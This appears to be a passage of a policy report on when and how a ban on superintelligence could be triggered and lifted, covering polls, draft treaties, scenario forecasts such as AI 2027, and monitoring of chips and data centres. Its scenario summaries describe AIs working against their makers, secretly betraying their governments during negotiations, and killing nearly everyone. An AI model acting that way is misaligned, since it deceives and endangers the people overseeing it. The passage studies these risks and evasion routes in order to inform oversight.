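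The split matters more for the lifting condition than for the headline. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe and everyone in the 34 per cent group came to support it, they and the 16 per cent already in favour would make up half the country, while 30 per cent would remain opposed on any terms. Nobody has said whether half would count as "strong" buy-in. If the threshold were two-thirds, support would fall just short, at 66 per cent, even if the whole ambiguous group also came to support it.

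The answer also depends on which options a pollster offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, another American research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to either an outright ban or a free-for-all. A ban that ends once AI is safe falls somewhere between those options, so the two polls don't directly contradict each other. But either side of a future argument about public buy-in could commission a survey that supported its position. Both polls also covered only Americans. A worldwide prohibition would presumably need public consent in other countries too, including China, where people may not feel free to contradict their government in a survey.

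### What would count as a scientific consensus?

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 per cent gave lower odds, so if "consensus" meant a majority who put the risk below one in ten, scientists had met the condition two years before the institute wrote it. The signatories clearly want much more than that, but the statement does not specify what share of scientists must agree or what level of risk they must agree on.

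The statement's condition that development "will be done safely" also requires more than a technical finding. Researchers might agree that a careful team could build a controllable superintelligence and still doubt that three companies racing each other will do so. The required consensus would have to cover the particular project, its owners and whoever supervises them.

Somebody would also have to choose the scientists. Many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them and stand to profit if the ban ends. Their knowledge would be useful, but including them would raise the suspicion that the industry had certified itself. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette poll most wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with national regulators close behind. The UN-backed Independent International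 Scientific Panel on AI is one candidate, but neither the statement nor any government has given it this job.

### A ban before there is anything to ban

The statement covers development, so its supporters can object before a superintelligence is finished. But they need some way to tell which unfinished projects are heading toward superintelligence. A company's declared ambition to build it is not a sufficient test, just as it would not be under MAIM, because many of the leading companies already declare that ambition.

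In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the signatories to mean that nobody should do anything with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence". This trigger would apply earlier than a test of the finished system, but it depends on a probability rather than an event, and the people concerned disagree wildly about that probability. Mowshowitz points out that the statement's loudest critics expect no superintelligence for years, so if they are right, it would hardly affect them yet. That is a good reply to the critics, but it also shows a problem with the trigger, because a developer who sincerely shared their view would never think it had met the condition.

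Mowshowitz recounts the best-known attack on the statement, by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with alarming powers. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people often need to establish a shared goal before they can work out a plan, and asked why the body Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, arguing that campaigners were right to demand a ban without first defining "child" or "labour".

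The history supports Tegmark up to a point. When Parliament barred children under nine from most British textile mills in 1833, the country did not yet register births, so the law relied on a surgeon to certify that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. The slogan came before this rough proxy for age. But inspectors could improve a bad proxy after seeing it fail, and a mill that broke the law could still be made to obey it. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. This difference is decisive for a trigger, because a government may get no second attempt at stopping a superintelligence.

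So the defence succeeds for the statement as a petition. Signatories have to accept that superintelligence should wait, and a Republican strategist and a Democratic official can both do that without agreeing on a FLOP threshold. In its open letter of March 2023, the institute had specified both a threshold and a duration, calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz complains that opponents have used that letter ever since to mock anyone worried about advanced AI.

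Vagueness also hides disagreements between supporters who would draft very different laws. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the statement, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, commenting on Mowshowitz's article, wanted the statement to cover human-level AI as well, arguing that more hardware or more copies would soon turn it into superintelligence.

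### How other plans would end the halt

| Plan | What would end the halt | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | A record of success in alignment, built up over years | The United States and China, which must both agree to raise the training limits |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | An agreement among states to supervise a slow recursion | The participating states |
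| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years in the first phase | Nobody needs to |
| The American bill | Nothing, since the ban is permanent | Congress could repeal it |

Alignment here means getting an AI to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A record of alignment is easier for outsiders to inspect than a consensus, because they can compare what developers predicted about their models with how the models behaved. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until the critical problems are solved.

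Their own account of the danger makes such a record hard to rely on, because they expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. Years of good behaviour from models trained below 10²⁴ FLOP would be weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Ball raised a related objection with the statement's defenders. He couldn't see how the research needed to meet the "until proven safe" condition would proceed under the ban, and said he would have kept quiet about a plain "never".

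The MIRI draft has an advantage here because its numerical limits can be raised in stages. The coalition could raise the cap tenfold, watch the new models for a few years, and raise it again. At three years per step, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take nine years. Raising the cap in stages helps only if problems appear gradually. The statement has no intermediate stages, so its prohibition would have to end all at once unless a treaty added them.

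Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take a different approach to the problem at the end of *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they look forward to an intelligence recursion that several states supervise together and run slowly, with little tolerance for risk. Each generation of AI could then supply evidence about the next. They would thus reach superintelligence through the same activity that they treat as a reason for sabotage when one country does it alone. Their position is coherent because they fear both a monopoly and an accident, and supervision by rivals reduces both risks.

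It conflicts with the other plans, though. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone has a system that could automate AI research, so a coalition that kept to their limits could not start even a slow recursion. The statement would permit one only after the consensus and the buy-in. If scientists need evidence from a recursion to reach that consensus, they can never meet the first condition.

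The conditions could be put in sequence, with an alignment record first, then scientific agreement, public consent, and finally a supervised recursion. The plans would still differ if Washington and Beijing agreed to go ahead while most scientists objected. *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves the decision to states. The MIRI agreement also gives the two governments the votes to raise the limits, even if the conditions its drafters hope they will wait for have not been met. Under the statement, the prohibition would have to stay, as it would if scientists were satisfied but the public was not. Even if both conditions were met, the statement would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition, because it only rules out lifting it sooner. A supporter of the permanent American ban can therefore sign the statement without contradiction, but could not accept either of the other two plans.

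### What officials and the organisers have said since

In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in the statement "Pacing the Frontier" that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly that September, up from three in 2017.

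Finland and Norway led the most specific official text of that week, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission supported it, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The leaders want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This has the form of a response trigger, and because the response is only a meeting, a false alarm would do little harm and the thresholds could be set low. But the leaders name no threshold and do not mention superintelligence, and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

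President Trump told the same assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he also referred to AI in general as "super intelligence". Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI, which is one more reason for a treaty to define its terms. His administration's alternative that month was an agreement with company executives, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

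The statement's organisers have meanwhile become more specific. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, calls on every country to license AI systems before development and before release, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". This is the nearest the institute has come to naming a trigger, and it is close to the MAIM red line. Aguirre does not say how much of the research AIs must be doing before it counts as recursive self-improvement. Four days later his colleague Mark Brakel asked for pressure on companies to "immediately limit" the use of recursive self-improvement, which, unlike a halt, would require a number for how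 much is allowed.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, returned to the subject on 23 November at a summit in Barbados, where he urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The contents he listed, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency, but no prohibition or threshold. He also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". To use that as a trigger, a government would need to measure how fast AI models are advancing and how fast the capacity to control their safety is growing, and there is no unit for the second.

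His co-host, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it should, and that the switch should be a condition of the sale. A small country could enforce that without inspections or missile strikes, but it would protect Barbados only from models it had bought.

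## What makes governments act in scenario forecasts

Forecasters try to predict when governments would act, whereas treaty drafters and campaigners say when they should. In the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), governments act very late. It is a month-by-month story about two fictional companies, OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In one ending the Americans race on, and in the other they slow down. *AI 2027* recommends neither, since its aim is to predict. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

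### The pace of research at each response

AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading AI company, makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with its AIs' help as it would in three weeks without them. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments but excludes gains from adding chips, which AI 2027 estimates supply about half of ordinary AI progress. A multiplier of *m* therefore speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of roughly (*m* + 1) ÷ 2, or about 5.5 when *m* is 10.

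| Date in the story | What prompts the response | Response | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China is six months behind and short of chips | China merges its AI research and starts a huge, guarded data centre | About 1.5 |
| February 2027 | Spies tell Beijing about Agent-2, a secret OpenBrain model | China steals the model | 3 |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain detects the theft | American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage | 3 |
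| August 2027 | Both governments grasp that AIs now do most of the research | Washington asks for a plan to strike Chinese data centres; Beijing seeks arms control and gets nowhere | 25 in America, 10 in China |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that the newest model may be working against its makers | Foreign leaders demand a pause; Washington joins an oversight committee at OpenBrain | About 50 |
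| December 2027, slowdown ending | America has put half the world's AI computing power into one project | China seeks a mutual slowdown and considers war; the two sides agree on nothing | Not given |
| July 2028, slowdown ending | The two countries' AIs propose a treaty | Both governments accept | Not given, but 200 in America and 150 in China by February |

In this story, no government announces a red line, and none acts because a measurement has crossed one. The first sabotage is retaliation for a theft. While the multiplier is 2 or 3, officials find it easy to think of the AIs as "good personal assistants". They take the situation seriously in August, when the multiplier is 25. In the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December.

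At August's speeds, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in a month and DeepCent makes ten, so each month of delay widens the gap by 15 months. At September's multiplier of 50, the six days that the MIRI draft treaty allows for an explanation and an inspection would be enough time for 300 days of ordinary algorithmic progress.

A red line at fully autonomous AI research would have come late too. In June, with the multiplier at 10, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its model, organized as a sort of company within the company. But people still supply some of the research ideas, and AI 2027 estimates that research would go half as fast without them, so OpenBrain could honestly deny that its research was fully autonomous. By September its staff can barely follow the work, and a rival that drew the line there would have three months left.

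These intervals are uncertain. The authors think progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in their story. Superintelligence would then arrive anywhere from about three and a half weeks to 20 months after the alarm in August, a range consistent with either side of the dispute over whether a rival could respond in time.

### Who knows what, and how

In the scenario AI 2027, China learns about Agent-2, an unreleased AI model, from spies who have been inside its developer, OpenBrain, for years. Only a few dozen American officials know what the model can do. The thieves use an insider's administrator access to copy it from about 25 servers in under two hours, taking roughly 4 per cent from each so that no single transfer stands out. An older AI that monitors network traffic notices something odd and quickly raises the alarm, but it is too late to get the model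 back.

A government watching for large training runs in China would have missed the theft of Agent-2, because DeepCent gains a leading model without training one. To prevent the theft, a compute limit would have to apply to OpenBrain, the company that trained the model. OpenBrain's previous public model already took 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's treaty, so under that treaty OpenBrain would not have built Agent-2.

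The American cyberattacks fail because China has moved many of its chips to a site cut off from outside networks. The move is visible from mid-2026, when China begins sending chips to a special zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. By the time of the theft, the zone holds 40 per cent of the country's AI computing power. A fortified data centre is one of the implicit triggers in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the Americans do nothing about this one while the multiplier is 1.5. When the multiplier is 3, they discover that their main means of sabotage no longer works. This is probably the most useful part of the scenario for anyone choosing a trigger.

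OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but "deployment" meant release to outside customers. The company keeps its best models for its own research, so the British government doesn't hear about them. A trigger tied to the release of a model would also miss models that a company only uses internally.

China also sees less of what happens inside OpenBrain as the danger grows. In August the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped and catches the last Chinese spy. He has already passed on the plans for Agent-4, the model that will soon run most of the company's research, but China has no source left to report on what the model does. Some of MAIM's defenders rely on spies for early monitoring, which lax security at AI companies makes possible. In this scenario, that monitoring ends when the multiplier is 25.

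### The deal that comes after superintelligence

In both endings, the trailing side asks for a deal and the leading side refuses. In the racing ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. China's leader fears that a more advanced American AI could overthrow his government, and his safety researchers have frightened him about losing control. He offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's executives ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he sides with them.

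In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 as a precaution and builds a more transparent model, Safer-1. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To regain it, the president closes the projects of the five next-largest American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. China has 10 per cent. The two countries' AIs are about equally capable at this point, but China recognizes that OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in computing power, which both governments can roughly estimate, will soon put the US ahead, and it considers going to war.

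In December the diplomats have several options, including a pause, a merged project and an international inspectorate, and engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify them. They still reach no agreement, because neither government wants to look weak or trusts the verification enough to stake its security on it. Meanwhile, sabotage continues, slowing DeepCent by 25 per cent in December and 40 per cent by February. These figures include the time DeepCent spends protecting itself, for instance by repeatedly testing its data for tampering. A 40 per cent slowdown turns three months of work into five, which is useful but does not stop DeepCent.

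The treaty comes in July 2028, when OpenBrain has had a superintelligence for three months. The AIs negotiate the terms, and the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government. The two countries then spend months replacing their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI. The racing ending has a very similar treaty in 2029, after which the jointly designed AI kills nearly everyone. The outcome depends on whether the American AI is loyal to its makers when it negotiates. By then people have no independent way to check, so an agreement this late can't achieve what the treaty drafters want.

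### Other scenarios and war games

Governments act sooner in *AI 2040*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Published in July 2026, it describes what they think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a series of "Mythos moments", named after the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in April 2026, makes the US government realize that it has no control over events while the race lasts. The United States then proposes a deal, and China accepts.

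In this story the president has to decide in 2028 or 2029, a year or two before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the result as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. According to an unofficial *Executive summary* of the plan, each country first declares its computing power, then everyone stops training new models, and the long negotiations begin only after that. Training resumes once companies have to publish their algorithms and open their models to others. Pausing first makes sense if negotiations are slow and research is fast. But it means relying on simple checks for as long as the talks last, and according to the summary, a longer pause gives a cheat more time to build superintelligence in secret.

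An accident could also prompt governments to act. One of eight scenarios from RAND, summarised by geopolitic.ro (2025), is "The Corked Bottle", in which a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). A disaster has an advantage as a trigger because everyone can see it, so nobody needs a spy to confirm it. But it is useless as a trigger if the first serious accident is one that people cannot recover from.

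RAND also runs exercises in which officials and experts advise an imaginary American president. By Girven's count, its team had run 52 of these two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that begins with American intelligence reporting that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

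The first of these events is close to the MAIM trigger of a bid for dominance, but the players' reactions give little reason to expect that it would produce restraint. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules so that American companies could go faster. They also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted a government able to check them quickly. Their responses to the same intelligence report depended on what they already believed. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

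*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but if the game is played once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A trigger has no role in a one-round game, because neither side gains by waiting for evidence. Triggers become useful when both sides expect many rounds and each can hold back until it sees the other cheat. Whether the AI race has more than one round depends on whether the winner of the first can prevent a second.

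The players Abecassis watched slowed each other's projects but stopped neither, much as this model predicts. In his essay for MIRI, he adds that he had yet to see an exercise in which even physical strikes halted AI development. This closely matches the partial slowdowns in *AI 2027*, but one of the two exercises he names is the *AI 2027* exercise, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the exercise and the scenario had been designed independently.

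### How the forecasts have fared

The authors' dates have moved both earlier and later. When they published, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. In July 2025 they moved their model's median for that milestone a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* then found that progress had run at 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. At 65 per cent of that pace, the events the story sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

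Forecast dates have since moved closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI ones. The project's next update estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months later than in the story.

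The authors' political predictions have been less accurate than their technical ones. The first major government decision in the story, China's merger of its AI companies in mid-2026, had not happened by the time of that update, and the authors count the section as a miss. They were roughly right that Chinese models would trail by about six months, but Beijing did not respond to that gap as they expected. They also overestimated how much public attention AI would get by now, which they call their biggest error.

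Kokotajlo foresaw sweeping controls on chip exports in a scenario he wrote in August 2021, over a year before the United States imposed them. The American and Chinese governments have been quicker to arrange talks than they are in *AI 2027*, where American diplomats brush off China's approaches when AI is making research 25 times as fast. Washington and Beijing planned an AI dialogue for September 2026, with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leading the American side. Around then, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies about twice as fast, which would mean a smaller speedup for research as a whole. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two sides to discuss slowing development but did not expect a treaty from the meeting.

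The newer forecasts are also harder to use as predictions of government behaviour. Their dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government stepping in to slow it. They show how much time a government might have to act, but not whether it would.

### Detail and likelihood

A common complaint about scenario forecasts is that each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the full sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening.

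Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, where he says he and his coauthors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vague forecast is more likely to come true, but he thinks a specific one is worth working through even if it is improbable. *AI 2027* itself makes a similar case, noting that the American military games out a war over Taiwan without knowing how one would go. Concrete claims can also be graded later, as Lifland and his coauthors have done with theirs.

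This is a good defence of using scenarios to find weaknesses in a trigger. The British definition of deployment and the hardened data centre are useful warnings even if OpenBrain's history never happens, because one plausible way around a trigger is enough to show that it needs fixing. But the scenarios don't show how likely that workaround is, or whether a trigger at a multiplier of 3 would be early enough.

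The scenarios also can't reliably predict what a real president would do. *AI 2027* has two endings, in which the oversight committee sees the same evidence but votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two people changing their minds. The scenarios are even less reliable about China. The players in the RAND scenario all advise Washington, so China's moves are scripted, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they are not China experts. Real leaders may also be influenced by reading the scenarios. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and a politician who has seen himself portrayed as acting too late might decide to act sooner, or might conclude that the other side is about to act.

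## Monitoring chips, data centres and training runs

In *AI 2027*, China's fortified data centre is visible for months before the Americans act. Most of what the plans would forbid is harder to spot. A government may have to look for a warehouse of chips, or for a forbidden training run inside a building it has known about for years.

Scher and colleagues give rough odds of finding a cluster of each size, based on their own judgement rather than a search.

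| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power for the computers | Prospects of finding it | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 85–210 MW | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 9–21 MW | Probably fairly easy for an intelligence service | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9–2.1 MW | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 85–210 kW | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 14–34 kW | Likely to be challenging | Two years |

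The lower power figures are calculated for chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a new American data centre. The higher ones are calculated for the Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, which need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work. The deadlines count from the day the treaty takes effect, and the drafters assume that each government is helping. Even with that help, they allow two years for the smallest clusters.

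### What satellites can see

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, already tracks large data centres with commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling capacity gives the power of the computers inside. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs gives the number of chips.

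In theory the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch's estimates have done better in practice. Epoch expects a given power figure to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time, which is more accurate than the seismic estimates used to monitor the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. A wrong assumption can still spoil the result, as it did with the rock under the Soviet test site. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The number of chips is less certain than the power, because the analysts usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

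The Huawei site is the best available test of whether satellite monitoring works inside China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates its construction building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, so a foreign government watching the site would have had 20 months' notice. The analysts could tell the building was running because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, which leaves coloured fringes around a spinning fan. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents between them.

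Huawei was not trying to hide the construction, though, which began with an official ceremony, and Epoch also used a local government announcement. Epoch's satellite images were infrequent. One building was not yet at full capacity on 5 March 2026 and was operating by 12 May, so the detection time D could have been two months. A state with its own satellites could take images far more often.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch estimates that it has located 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It leaves out much of the rest deliberately, because its database concentrates on the United States and mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024. Epoch also says it is likely to miss sites below about 100 megawatts. That much power would run about 118,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, or 48,000 with Huawei's.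 Epoch's work therefore supports the drafters' claim about clusters of 100,000, with little margin, but doesn't really test their claim about clusters of 10,000. The drafters are relying on intelligence services to find those smaller clusters, and outsiders can't check how often the services succeed.

Amazon's standard data centres are harder to identify in satellite imagery because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Amazon presumably chose the design for ordinary business reasons, but a state that wanted to hide AI chips could copy it. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* draws on Epoch's project and recommends imagery as one of several methods for monitoring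 future agreements, which seems about right.

### Power lines and smelters

Electricity use is a second way to find a large site. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible too. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, since smelters also use enormous amounts of power and somebody could convert one into a secret data centre.

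This method stops working at a cluster size somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. For 1,000 chips, the drafters don't list power monitoring as useful and rate satellite images as only somewhat useful. A cluster that size draws one or two megawatts, about as much as a large hospital or a small factory, and every big country has thousands of such buildings.

More efficient chips are also making a given amount of computing easier to hide. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for record power capacity at ten months. If both trends hold, each megawatt at the largest sites will support about 1.4 times as much computing every year. A power threshold that just covers a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents today would not cover one of 20,000 in two years, and better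 algorithms would make the larger cluster more useful still.

### Following the chips

A government can also start monitoring at the factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these few places could count the new chips leaving them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It let inspectors stay outside former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that came out.

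Chips are much harder to count once they have left the factory. For example, the United States has used export controls since October 2022 to try to keep advanced AI chips out of China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent interval for the smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

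Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by how much each was likely to sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close. But the first method depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts at between 10 and 80 per cent. Epoch based its central guess of 25 per cent on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no direct measurement.

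The same report shows how investigators can know that chips are missing without knowing where they went. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an open database that combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate how the world's AI chips are distributed among countries. Analysts can make such estimates without a rival's permission. They can also look for chips being sold online. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces.

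Chip smuggling might be less common under a treaty than it has been under the export controls. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so brokers advertise, and if Beijing enforced a treaty, the police could use the advertisements to find them. The smuggling figures are a better guide to what a rival could learn if Beijing did not cooperate. They would overstate this if the Chinese government itself were the buyer, since a state project has no need to advertise.

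### Four ways to stay out of sight

*Chips already sold.* Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of that total, about 220,000 H100-equivalents would still be missing, enough for two clusters of 100,000.

*Many small sites.* A state could spread 100,000 H100-equivalents over 100 buildings, and the drafters are unsure whether anyone could find sites that small. The chips would have to share results over long distances, which slows training, and every building would need technicians who might talk. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be over 99 per cent. But finding one site would not necessarily expose the others. Epoch AI thinks developers may spread their training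 over more clusters for ordinary reasons, so a scattered training run would not prove bad intent.

*Domestic production.* The Horinger site runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales records. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If so, Western and Taiwanese sales records would cover a smaller share of China's chips. Satellite images can show China's chip factories but not how many chips they produce.

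Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence services may be unable to see inside military facilities. They propose relying on whistleblowers at these sites and offering them protection and asylum. They doubt that any large secret government AI site exists yet. If they are right, it is easier to start monitoring now than later, because governments can look for new construction.

### The largest clusters and runs in late 2026

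Epoch AI listed these as the four largest known sites by computing capacity in late November 2026. The table also includes Horinger for comparison. The last column assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed, as in the earlier table of training times.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for the computers | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 25 hours |
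| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 28 hours |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 34 hours |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 36 hours |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | 14 days |

These times are minimums, since the buildings at a site may not be networked together and the owner may need most of the chips for customers. New Carlisle draws the most power but has a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2, so ranking sites by power draw would put them in the wrong order. If it worked as a single cluster, Colossus 2 could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 minutes.

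The largest training run in Epoch AI's public records as of September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. Aguirre's proposed cap is 10²⁷ FLOP.

Some of the best models need much less training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. A commenter points out that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released this year, so its largest could have used more.

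Even with that caveat, the finding is a problem for plans to monitor only the giant sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, drawing perhaps 10 or 20 megawatts. A secret project that knew Anthropic's methods could therefore train a model of this class in a building near the limit of what the drafters expect spies to find. A cluster of 1,000 would take more than three years, so sites that small are less of a concern. As backslashN notes, the finding is especially a problem for the plan in *AI 2040*, in which companies publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them.

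### Training or inference?

Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and the building looks much the same from above in each case. Epoch often can't tell which company is using a site, because the rental contracts are secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better tracking, such as rules that make sellers identify their customers.

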